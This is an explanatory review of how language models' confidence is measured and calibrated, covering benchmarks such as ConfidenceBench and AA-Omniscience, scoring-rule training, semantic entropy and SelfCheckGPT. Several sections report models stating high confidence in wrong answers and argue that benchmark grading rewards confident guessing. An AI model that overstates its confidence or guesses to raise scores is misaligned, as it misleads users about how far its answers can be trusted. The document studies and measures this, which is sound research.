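Humanity's Last Exam is an extremely hard test of 2,500 expert-written questions. When it appeared in January 2025, leading models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly while stating high confidence, and their calibration errors were mostly above 80%. Models now do far better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives a score of 53% for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. But better scores reduce the calibration error even if a model gets no better at judging what it knows. A model that states 90% confidence on every question has a calibration error of about 80 points when it gets a tenth of them right and 37 points when it gets 53% right. A falling error on this exam is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless discrimination has also improved.

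### Two hundred private questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen somewhat newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions. ffrench-Constant wrote the questions by hand and kept them private so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data. Fifty require the model to picture a physical scene, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another fifty are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer. Fifty more ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The last fifty are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

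Each model answered all the questions three times and gave a probability with each answer, on a scale where 100 meant certainty and 25 a random guess. The score was the Brier score. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% gets

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Nearly all its confidence figures were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%, and too many of its high-confidence answers were wrong. It was among the newest models tested, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

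The honest guesser is a low bar for a model that gets most questions right. Ferrer and Ramos use a stricter comparison, dividing a system's Brier score by the score it would have gotten by always stating its overall accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so always stating 82.7% would have given it a score of about 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 is 72% of that. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time but had a nearly identical Brier score of 0.105, about 50% of the 0.208 that always stating 70.5% would have given. The volunteer knew fewer answers than the model but largely made up for it by having a better idea of which answers were wrong. However, this was only one person, whose accuracy ranged from 92% on the spatial questions to 28% on the unknowable ones, which makes right and wrong answers easier to tell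 apart.

On the unknowable questions, models tended to state 25%, as they should if they had no information, but they picked the right option far more often than one time in four. Something in the options evidently helped them choose without changing the probability they stated. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge, stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions, and these instructions supplied a value to use for a guess.

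### The same answer from a different speaker

The other check is to reword the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had lowered P(True) by moving an answer from the assistant's turn in a chat to the user's, and they found that the same change had a larger effect on stated confidence. When asked for a percentage, the six open models gave an average of 18 points more if the answer was in the assistant's turn. On a seven-step verbal scale, converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2, the only closed model tested, showed gaps of 11 and 22 points.

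One might expect the opposite from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which should raise confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect ownership bias and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. The name is loose, though, because the model need not have produced the answer. In the main experiment, they placed each of the four options for every exam question in the assistant's turn, including options the model would never have chosen, and that position alone raised confidence. The effect persisted in open-ended questions, with average gaps of 17 points for percentages and 20 for phrases.

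Confidence was also inconsistent when the options were judged one at a time. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidence in all four should add up to 100%. Depending on the prompt, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the options came from the assistant, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Michael and colleagues avoided this by having the model give probabilities for all the options together and rescaling any that did not add up to 100%. So "stated confidence" means somewhat different things in the two studies, and the choice of prompt can affect it more than the choice of model.

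Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model to rate its confidence. This requires no extra resources and improved calibration in every comparison on the exam questions. How much it helps to find errors is less clear, because it lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which does not separate them.

Asking a model to state its confidence is mainly useful when token probabilities are unavailable, or when training has improved its stated confidence. Earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in chat models, but their own results favour reading the probability of a verdict. Across the six chat models, average ECE was 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for P(True). Three of every four options were wrong, so overstating confidence raised ECE considerably.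 Kumaran's comparison of stated numbers with answer-letter probabilities also favours the probabilities.

### Declining to answer

A model that can answer "I don't know" gives the user a confidence score with only two values. It declines when its estimated chance of being right is below a threshold. The user can't tell an answer that barely passed from one that is nearly certain, but the result is easy to act on.

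Abstentions are hard to grade, and researchers have handled them differently. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure" because their plan had no rule for scoring them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, since leaving refusals out would have made models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. They also found that most refusals on the book questions concerned copyright, so a model may decline for reasons unrelated to its confidence. According to their summary of AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of many kinds of unanswerable question, training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining.

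The most closely watched test of abstention is AA-Omniscience, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one, and gets nothing for declining. The result is scaled to run from −100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would get zero.

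The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the version launched in October 2026, defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't answer correctly. A model with 68% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 70% is therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions (0.70 × 32%), not 70%.

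The published figures make it possible to work out what share of all questions a model got wrong:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 53% | about 41% | about 6% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and are for the original questions. Version 1.1 dropped the ones that had become too easy, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others.

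Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the list, but Gemini 4 Carbon had a better net score because it declined to answer far more often. Of Carbon's answers that were either right or wrong, about 93% were right, compared with about 76% of Fable's. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, and that of Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, was 4%, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. Whatever Google changed, its models now decline most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

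Anthropic's models had meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. Opus 5's hallucination rate was 50%, 14 points above its predecessor's, because, as The Decoder reports, it answered more often when unsure. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Fable 5.1, against 63.6% for Fable 5, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. By these figures, Fable 5.1 got an additional 1.8% of the questions right and an additional 1.8% wrong. In effect, half of its extra answers were right, so its net score did not change. In November, 24tv.ua's *Anthropic випустила нову модель Claude Fable, яка обійшла GPT-6 Astra*, a Ukrainian news report, described the newer Fable 5.2 as hallucinating less often than Opus 5.5 and other recent Claude models, but gave no rate.

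OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the original version in September with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the same list, at 1%. A model can easily achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

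In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring encourages this guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Developers compare models on these benchmarks and train them towards higher scores, which selects for models that guess.

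Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, one model abstains and the other guesses and is right 25% of the time. The guesser gets 700 right and 300 wrong, so it ranks first on accuracy, 70% to 60%, even though the abstainer makes no errors. A test that awards a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error gives the guesser 400 points and the abstainer 600.

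Kalai and colleagues conclude that a few additional hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They want the main benchmarks themselves to deduct points for errors and to announce the deduction in the instructions. With a deduction of k points, answering pays on average only if

c − k(1 − c) > 0, that is, if c > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and if it loses nine points, only above 90%. A model given this rule can choose when to answer, and graders can check how well it chooses at several deductions.

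The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and AA-Omniscience shows that it affects real rankings. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first because of its low hallucination rate, although Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. It is less certain how much of current models' behaviour the argument explains. Kalai and colleagues would predict the fall in the Gemini models' hallucination rate after a prominent test began to penalise errors, but at first sight they would not predict the rise in Anthropic's models over much of the same period. However, with a one-point deduction for errors, answers that are right half the time leave the score unchanged on average, and the extra answers from Fable 5.1 were right at that rate. Because those answers would still raise accuracy, a developer who also cared about accuracy tables would have had good reason to let the model give them.

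A more serious objection is that the argument concerns whether a model answers, and explains little about the confidence it states. On a test that counts only right answers, a model would lose no points for writing "Sydney, but I'm only 35% sure", so it could guess at everything and still warn its users. Something else must explain why models write "95%" instead, such as reward models that give higher scores to an assured tone, or the effect of the assistant's turn.

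Penalties also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. If a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, the best response to a heavy penalty is to decline every question, which someone who wants answers may find worse than guessing. Changing the grading removes an incentive to hide uncertainty, but the rest depends on how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

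### Rewarding an honest number

Developers can put a scoring rule into training without waiting for benchmarks to change. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reason about a question, answer it, and then state a probability p that the answer was right. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already trained models with the same rule, written as one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. The two forms agree because 1 − (1 − p)² equals 2p − p².

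As with the Brier score itself, an honest report earns the most on average. If the true chance of being right is c, an honest report earns c² on average, so the model is also rewarded for answering more accurately. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence. Under the combined rule, that answer earns nothing, while a correct answer given with full confidence earns one point.

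Reinforcement learning with this reward compares several responses to the same question. Among wrong responses, the most confident lose the most.

The best-known result concerns HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Guo and colleagues report that, after training, the share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 fell from 92.2% to 4.0%, while accuracy barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.6%. Their more detailed breakdown suggests that the cut-off was 0.7, not 0.5. Over all five question sets, it puts 3.9% of the trained model's wrong answers above 0.7 and another 31.0% between 0.5 and 0.7, which is inconsistent with a total of about 4% above 0.5. According to that breakdown, the share of HotpotQA errors above 0.5 fell from 95.3% to 29.2%, which is still a large improvement.

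The other question sets show how uneven the improvement was. In each pair, the figure before training comes first:

| | Accuracy | Errors with confidence above 0.5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35.7% → 35.6% | 95.3% → 29.2% | 0.459 → 0.085 |
| MuSiQue | 12.1% → 14.4% | 90.1% → 19.2% | 0.543 → 0.089 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.4% → 28.0% | 88.4% → 38.6% | 0.407 → 0.164 |
| Natural Questions | 46.5% → 48.2% | 98.1% → 60.2% | 0.367 → 0.033 |
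| TriviaQA | 63.9% → 68.4% | 96.7% → 37.3% | 0.242 → 0.211 |

On TriviaQA, the easiest set, training hardly changed ECE, but the model went from much too confident to much too underconfident. After training, its average confidence was 0.545 on right answers and 0.329 on wrong ones, or about 0.48 overall, although it was right 68% of the time. The hard-easy effect therefore persisted despite a training method designed to produce calibrated confidence.

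Some of the fall in confident errors therefore comes from the model lowering its confidence in everything. Its confidence in right answers on HotpotQA now averaged only 0.534. But discrimination also improved, which rescaling alone could not have achieved. Guo and colleagues had the model answer 500 questions repeatedly and compared its confidence with how often it succeeded. When it stated a confidence of at least 0.7, its success rate was 24% before training and 78% after. When it stated less than 0.3, the rate was 7% before and 10% after. However, the group with the 78% success rate contained only 62 of the 500 questions.

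Methods that need less computation did less well in the same study. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.357 over the five sets. P(True) lowered it to 0.340, temperature scaling to 0.185, and the scoring-rule reward to 0.036. Supervised fine-tuning on examples with suitable confidence figures also made wrong answers less confident, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.5% to between 21% and 22.4%, whereas with the reward it rose to 27.4%. When Guo and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell to 0.039, but mostly because the model usually got the questions wrong and stated low confidence on nearly all of them. This is close to the imaginary System A from the first section.

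Guo and colleagues compared the Llama model's token probabilities before and after training and found that they had changed mainly at the digits of the confidence figure and very little in the reasoning. They take this to mean that the model already contained some information about its reliability and that training taught it to express that information. If so, an untrained model that habitually answers "90" contains information about its reliability that it could have expressed but didn't. The experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters and factual questions with short answers, so they don't show how much unexpressed information of this kind the largest models contain.

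Guo and colleagues also trained a separate version to write a marker, the word "uncertain" in angle brackets, at any point in its reasoning where it seemed unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Under these rewards, using the marker earns more points on average whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%.

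After training, the model used the marker in roughly 82% of its wrong answers, up from 46% when the researchers only asked the untrained model to use it. But it also used the marker in about 36% of its right answers, up from 3%. Training made the model much more likely to flag its answers, but it is doubtful that it made the model better at telling wrong answers from right ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model, because the untrained model often failed to finish with a clear answer. Those failures counted as errors and were perhaps easy to flag.

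## Asking the same question many times and measuring disagreement

Anyone who can query a model can ask it the same question ten times and compare the answers. This requires neither token probabilities nor retraining. If the question has only one right answer and the model gives different ones, some of them must be wrong. The comparison must be of meaning, not wording, because the same answer can be phrased in many ways.

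Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a general method for detecting confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. These errors vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

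### The algorithm

The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used 1.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups. It compares each new answer with the first answer in each existing group and judges whether each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. If both directions hold, the answer joins the group. An answer that fits no group starts a new one.
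3. Each group's probability is the sum of its answers' length-normalised probabilities, divided by the total for all groups. If the provider hides token probabilities, the share of answers in the group serves instead. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete variant and found that it worked about as well.
4. The entropy of these group probabilities is

SE = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

The second step checks entailment in both directions because one answer may contain more information than another. For example, "Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "Canberra", but not the reverse.

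Suppose that of ten answers, five mean Canberra, three Sydney and two Melbourne. The discrete variant gives

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

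The two imaginary models from the discussion of wordings show why answers need to be grouped by meaning. Model X put 95% of its probability on Canberra but spread it over three phrasings, while model Y split its probability 55 to 45 between Canberra and Sydney.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over wordings | 1.22 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Entropy over wordings makes X look less certain than Y, and grouping by meaning reverses the order.

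A simpler measure is the share of samples that agree with a given answer, but it ignores how the other samples are distributed. Ten samples might split into groups of 5 and 5, groups of 5, 3 and 2, or one group of 5 and five answers that each appear once. The leading answer's share is 0.5 in all three cases, but the entropies are 0.69, 1.03 and 1.50. Unlike entropy, the share is specific to an answer. In the example above, Canberra gets 0.5 and Melbourne 0.2, whereas the entropy is 1.03 whichever answer the user sees. The share also lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve directly as a confidence score. Entropy can only rank questions until someone uses graded answers to fit a conversion from entropy to confidence.

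### The founding result

Farquhar and colleagues used five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and elementary mathematics problems. They left out the background passages that come with some sets, because models given the passages made too few errors to study. Six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered 400 questions from each set in full sentences. GPT-3.5 grouped the ten sampled answers to each question. GPT-4 compared a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, with the reference answer.

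| Score | AUROC, average of 30 model and question-set pairs |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and graded examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The classifier did worse when it was trained on a different set of questions from the ones it was tested on, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in today's much larger models.

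Farquhar and colleagues state that the method doesn't catch consistent mistakes, such as misconceptions learned from training data or systematic failures of reasoning. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues more generally that most such methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. Catching a repeated error requires another source of information, such as a different model's answers.

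How much this matters depends on how common repeated errors are. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a principal kind of error, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle detect other kinds too. This is weak evidence, since the classifier was simple and trained on only 400 questions per set, and a better one might have beaten semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post about the work by Oxford's OATML group, makes the more modest claim that users can be "moderately confident" of ruling out a careless error.

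### Finding the false claims in a longer text

A biography can contain twenty true statements and three false ones, so a single score for the whole text is of little use. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) scored each sentence separately. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% of the sentences were fully accurate. For each passage, they then sampled 20 more at temperature 1 and checked how far these supported each sentence of the original. In the most accurate version, a language model compares the sentence with each sampled passage and outputs "Yes" if the passage supports it or "No" if it doesn't. The sentence's score is the average over the 20 samples, with "Yes" counted as 0 and "No" as 1.

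Manakul and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on how common the target is. Since 73% of the sentences contained errors, scoring sentences at random gives 73 out of 100 for detecting errors.

| Score | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average log-probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
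| SelfCheckGPT with a small entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a language model as checker | 93.4 | 67.1 |

Probabilities from a surrogate model, LLaMA-30B, scored only 75.4 at detecting inaccurate sentences, barely better than random. This is evidence against substituting another model's probabilities when a provider hides those of the original model. The correlation between the passage scores and the human labels was 0.76 with 4 samples and 0.78 with 20, so most of the benefit of sampling came from the first few samples.

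The results don't carry over to every kind of text. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) applied the version with the small entailment model to solutions of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The correlation for ranking whole passages, which was 0.74 on the biographies, fell to 0.05. One likely reason is that correct solutions can use different methods, so a valid step in one may have no counterpart in another.

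Resampling biographies raises a similar problem, because one version may describe the person's family and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested one claim at a time. They took GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people and had a model split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were wrong. For each claim, the model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions, with the original claim counted among the answers to each. This score found false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, though P(True) did slightly better once a system discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims. The method requires 18 extra answers per claim, or almost 130 for an average biography, and must then compare their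 meanings. The main source of mistakes was the generated questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

### A benchmark of scientific questions

These studies tested discrimination but did not test calibration. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) measured both for SelfCheckGPT with a tiny Llama model. On one question set, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.62 for the probability of the whole answer, but both scores had an expected calibration error of about 0.29.

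Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, examined calibration on a much larger scale, with 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models. The questions came from seven sets, ranging from school science to GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions designed so that a web search won't answer them. The models reasoned at length before answering. Müller and colleagues computed four confidence scores from the same saved responses, so that differences between scores could not come from differences between samples:

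| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few high values dominated, with no relation to accuracy in ordinary chat models and a slight one in some reasoning models |
| P(True) | Many models gave nearly everything a score close to 1 |
| Claim-conditioned probability, a product of token scores that ignores changes of wording | Fell towards 0 in long answers, right or wrong |
| Answer consistency, the share of ten samples that agree | Followed accuracy across model families and question sets |

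Only answer consistency was well calibrated. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately ten times, and the score was the share of judgments that agreed. For calculations, the score was the share of samples with the same final number.

Müller and colleagues excluded semantic entropy because they regarded it as a method for single claims and found it too computationally demanding for answers of thousands of tokens. The benchmark therefore supports counting votes but doesn't show whether semantic entropy would do better or worse. One of its summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also not enough to establish calibration. If accuracy rose steadily from 60% to 80% as confidence rose from 0 to 1, the correlation would be perfect even though calibration was poor. The calibration plots are better evidence because they compare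 confidence with accuracy directly.

Müller and colleagues suggest that answer consistency works because it compares separate attempts, while the other scores come from a single one. This fits Yaldiz and colleagues' finding that a single chain of reasoning usually ends in near-certainty. Different chains can still reach different answers. In the benchmark, however, the answer-letter probabilities of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread over several options, while those of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral concentrated on one. The Qwen3 result conflicts with Yaldiz and colleagues' results, although they tested smaller versions on different questions.

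### When disagreement misleads

The grouping step can separate answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that differ. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The checker put these in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer. If ten answers split evenly in this way, the entropy is 0.69 when it should be 0. Merging answers that differ hides an error. OATML reports that a checker treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent in answers to a question about which of them encephalitis inflames. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) found that the entailment model occasionally put identical answers in different groups. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025), better grouping accounted for most of an improvement in AUROC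 of up to 16%. Kernel language entropy, a refinement listed in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), uses degrees of similarity instead of all-or-nothing grouping, so a year and a date within it can count as nearly the same.

Temperature changes the result even when the grouping is perfect. If the probabilities of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 at temperature 1, the semantic entropy is 0.82. It falls to about 0.60 at temperature 0.5 and to zero at temperature 0. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) warns that sampling methods should not be expected to work at very low temperatures. Studies disagree about the best setting. *Semantic Uncertainty* found 0.5 best on two question sets, while Farquhar and colleagues noticed that the details of sampling made little difference. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy scored 0.55 on one performance measure at temperature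 0.3 and 0.77 at 1.4. Someone who can choose the temperature should therefore test several values on graded questions.

Even at a suitable temperature, a model's answers may not vary enough. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give answers with nearly the same meaning even when the models are uncertain, which pushes the entropy towards zero. Reinforcement learning can cause this by concentrating probability on one answer.

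Questions with several right answers cause false alarms. If a model asked to name one of the Beatles picks each of the four equally often, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. That is higher than in the Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne example, even though every answer is correct. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that current methods of estimating uncertainty work well on unambiguous questions but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones. Most benchmarks contain only unambiguous questions, so their scores are little evidence of how well the methods work on the vaguer requests that people often make.

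### The price of more samples

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer. It says about five samples are enough and that comparing the answers accounts for much of the remaining computation. Reasoning models require more computation because their responses are long. In Müller and colleagues' benchmark, these models' responses to GPQA questions averaged about 4,200 tokens, so ten samples used about 42,000 tokens for a single answer option.

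Small samples also miss disagreement. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time, five samples will all contain that answer in about a third of cases, making the measured entropy zero. On 175 programming problems, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) found that GPT-4o's average semantic entropy rose from 1.22 with 5 samples to 2.23 with 30, and grew much more slowly after that. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports the same kind of underestimate for entropy over whole texts. A threshold chosen using one number of samples is therefore wrong for a different number.

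Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the computation required. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy more efficiently. In its experiments, running the language model took more than a week on one graphics processor, while calculating the entropies took about 12 minutes, so any large reduction in computing time has to come from generating fewer answers. Semantic entropy probes reduce computation the most, by estimating the entropy from a model's internal activations in a single pass. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) also works from a single response.

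*BEACON* (2026) combines 31 measurements, including semantic entropy. Its best run reached an AUROC of 0.825 on its own benchmark, where semantic entropy alone got 0.595 and approximations of SelfCheckGPT got 0.579. The comparison may understate the rival methods, since the paper is promoting a new one. Still, the gap between semantic entropy's 0.595 here and its 0.790 in the Oxford experiments shows how much a detector's score depends on the questions, the models and how researchers grade the answers.

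### Graders that inflate the scores

To calculate an AUROC, researchers must first mark each answer right or wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. The score combines the share of the answer's words and the share of the reference's words that match, and an answer passes if its score exceeds a threshold such as 0.3. At that threshold, the correct answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" fails with a score of 0.29 if the reference is "Canberra", while the wrong answer "3 October 1998" passes with a score of 0.67 if the reference is "1 October 1998".

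*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) graded the answers of two small models on three question sets twice, with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o-mini as judge. On 200 answers that people had also graded, the judge's agreement with them was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The sample deliberately included cases in which the two graders disagreed, so the difference is probably smaller on ordinary answers. The average AUROCs of three detectors changed as follows:

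| | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity, the inverse of length-normalised probability | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore, the spread of several answers' internal representations | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Eigenscore beats semantic entropy on both models when answers are graded with ROUGE-L, but does worse on both when the judge grades them. The largest change was in perplexity's score on Mistral's answers to Google queries, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that is relative to the lower score, and the drop is 31% of the original score.

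*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains how grading mistakes can make a detector look better than it is. Random mistakes pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 without giving any method an advantage. But if something affects both the grader's mistakes and the detector's scores, the detector's AUROC is inflated. For example, ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong even when they are right, and a detector based on the probability of the whole answer also tends to flag them, because that probability falls with length. In the paper's comparison of seven graders, language-model judges were the least biased by length and the closest to human judgment.

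Length may also be a real sign of error, since wrong answers in *The Illusion of Progress* tended to be longer even when the judge did the grading. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten samples reached an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, against 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Average length beat semantic entropy in only one of the six combinations of model and question set and tied in another, although the paper says that such simple measures rival or exceed sophisticated detectors. It also requires the same ten samples, so it saves only the step of comparing their meanings. The length of a single answer, which takes almost no computation to measure, did worse, at 0.671 and 0.693. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, length ranked last among the detectors when a language model did the grading.

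This criticism has little effect on the main Oxford result, because GPT-4 graded the sentence-length answers and Farquhar and colleagues checked its grades against human ones. It does weaken many comparisons in which a newer method beats semantic entropy under word-overlap grading. *Lowest Span Confidence* still reports results graded by ROUGE-L, along with a second set graded by similarity of meaning. Santilli and colleagues warn that language-model judges can also distort results, because if the same model both groups the answers and grades them, its mistakes in the two tasks may coincide and raise the score.

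Questions with exact answers reduce the need for a judge, but some bias can remain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that exact matching marks a response wrong when the grader can't tell which option it chose, and that how often this happens depends on the response's length. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* uses tasks in which a program can check each small part of a long answer. It finds that reasoning made models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

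## Errors that change from run to run and errors that repeat

Repeated sampling can't expose an error that a model makes every time. Its value therefore depends on how many of the model's errors vary from run to run, and on whether that number changes as models get larger or reason for longer.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide a predictor's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance measures how far individual attempts scatter around their average. In textbooks, the attempts usually come from retraining a model on different data. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead ran the same model repeatedly on each question.

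To calculate the two parts, one writes each answer as a list, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other. If option A of four is right, the target y is (1, 0, 0, 0). With f for the answer in a single run and f̄ for the average over all runs,

average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f̄ − f‖²

error = squared bias + variance

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists. This is the Brier score extended to several options, and it runs from 0 to 2.

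Suppose six of ten runs choose A, the correct answer, and four choose B. The average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). A right run has a squared error of 0 and a wrong one has a squared error of 2, so the average is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The squared distance from the average answer is 0.32 for a right run and 0.72 for a wrong one, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48.

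Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error, which is 0.6 in this case. Three other cases help to show how the measure behaves:

| Answers, with A right | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six A, four B | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Ten B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine A, one B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Random guesses among four options | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

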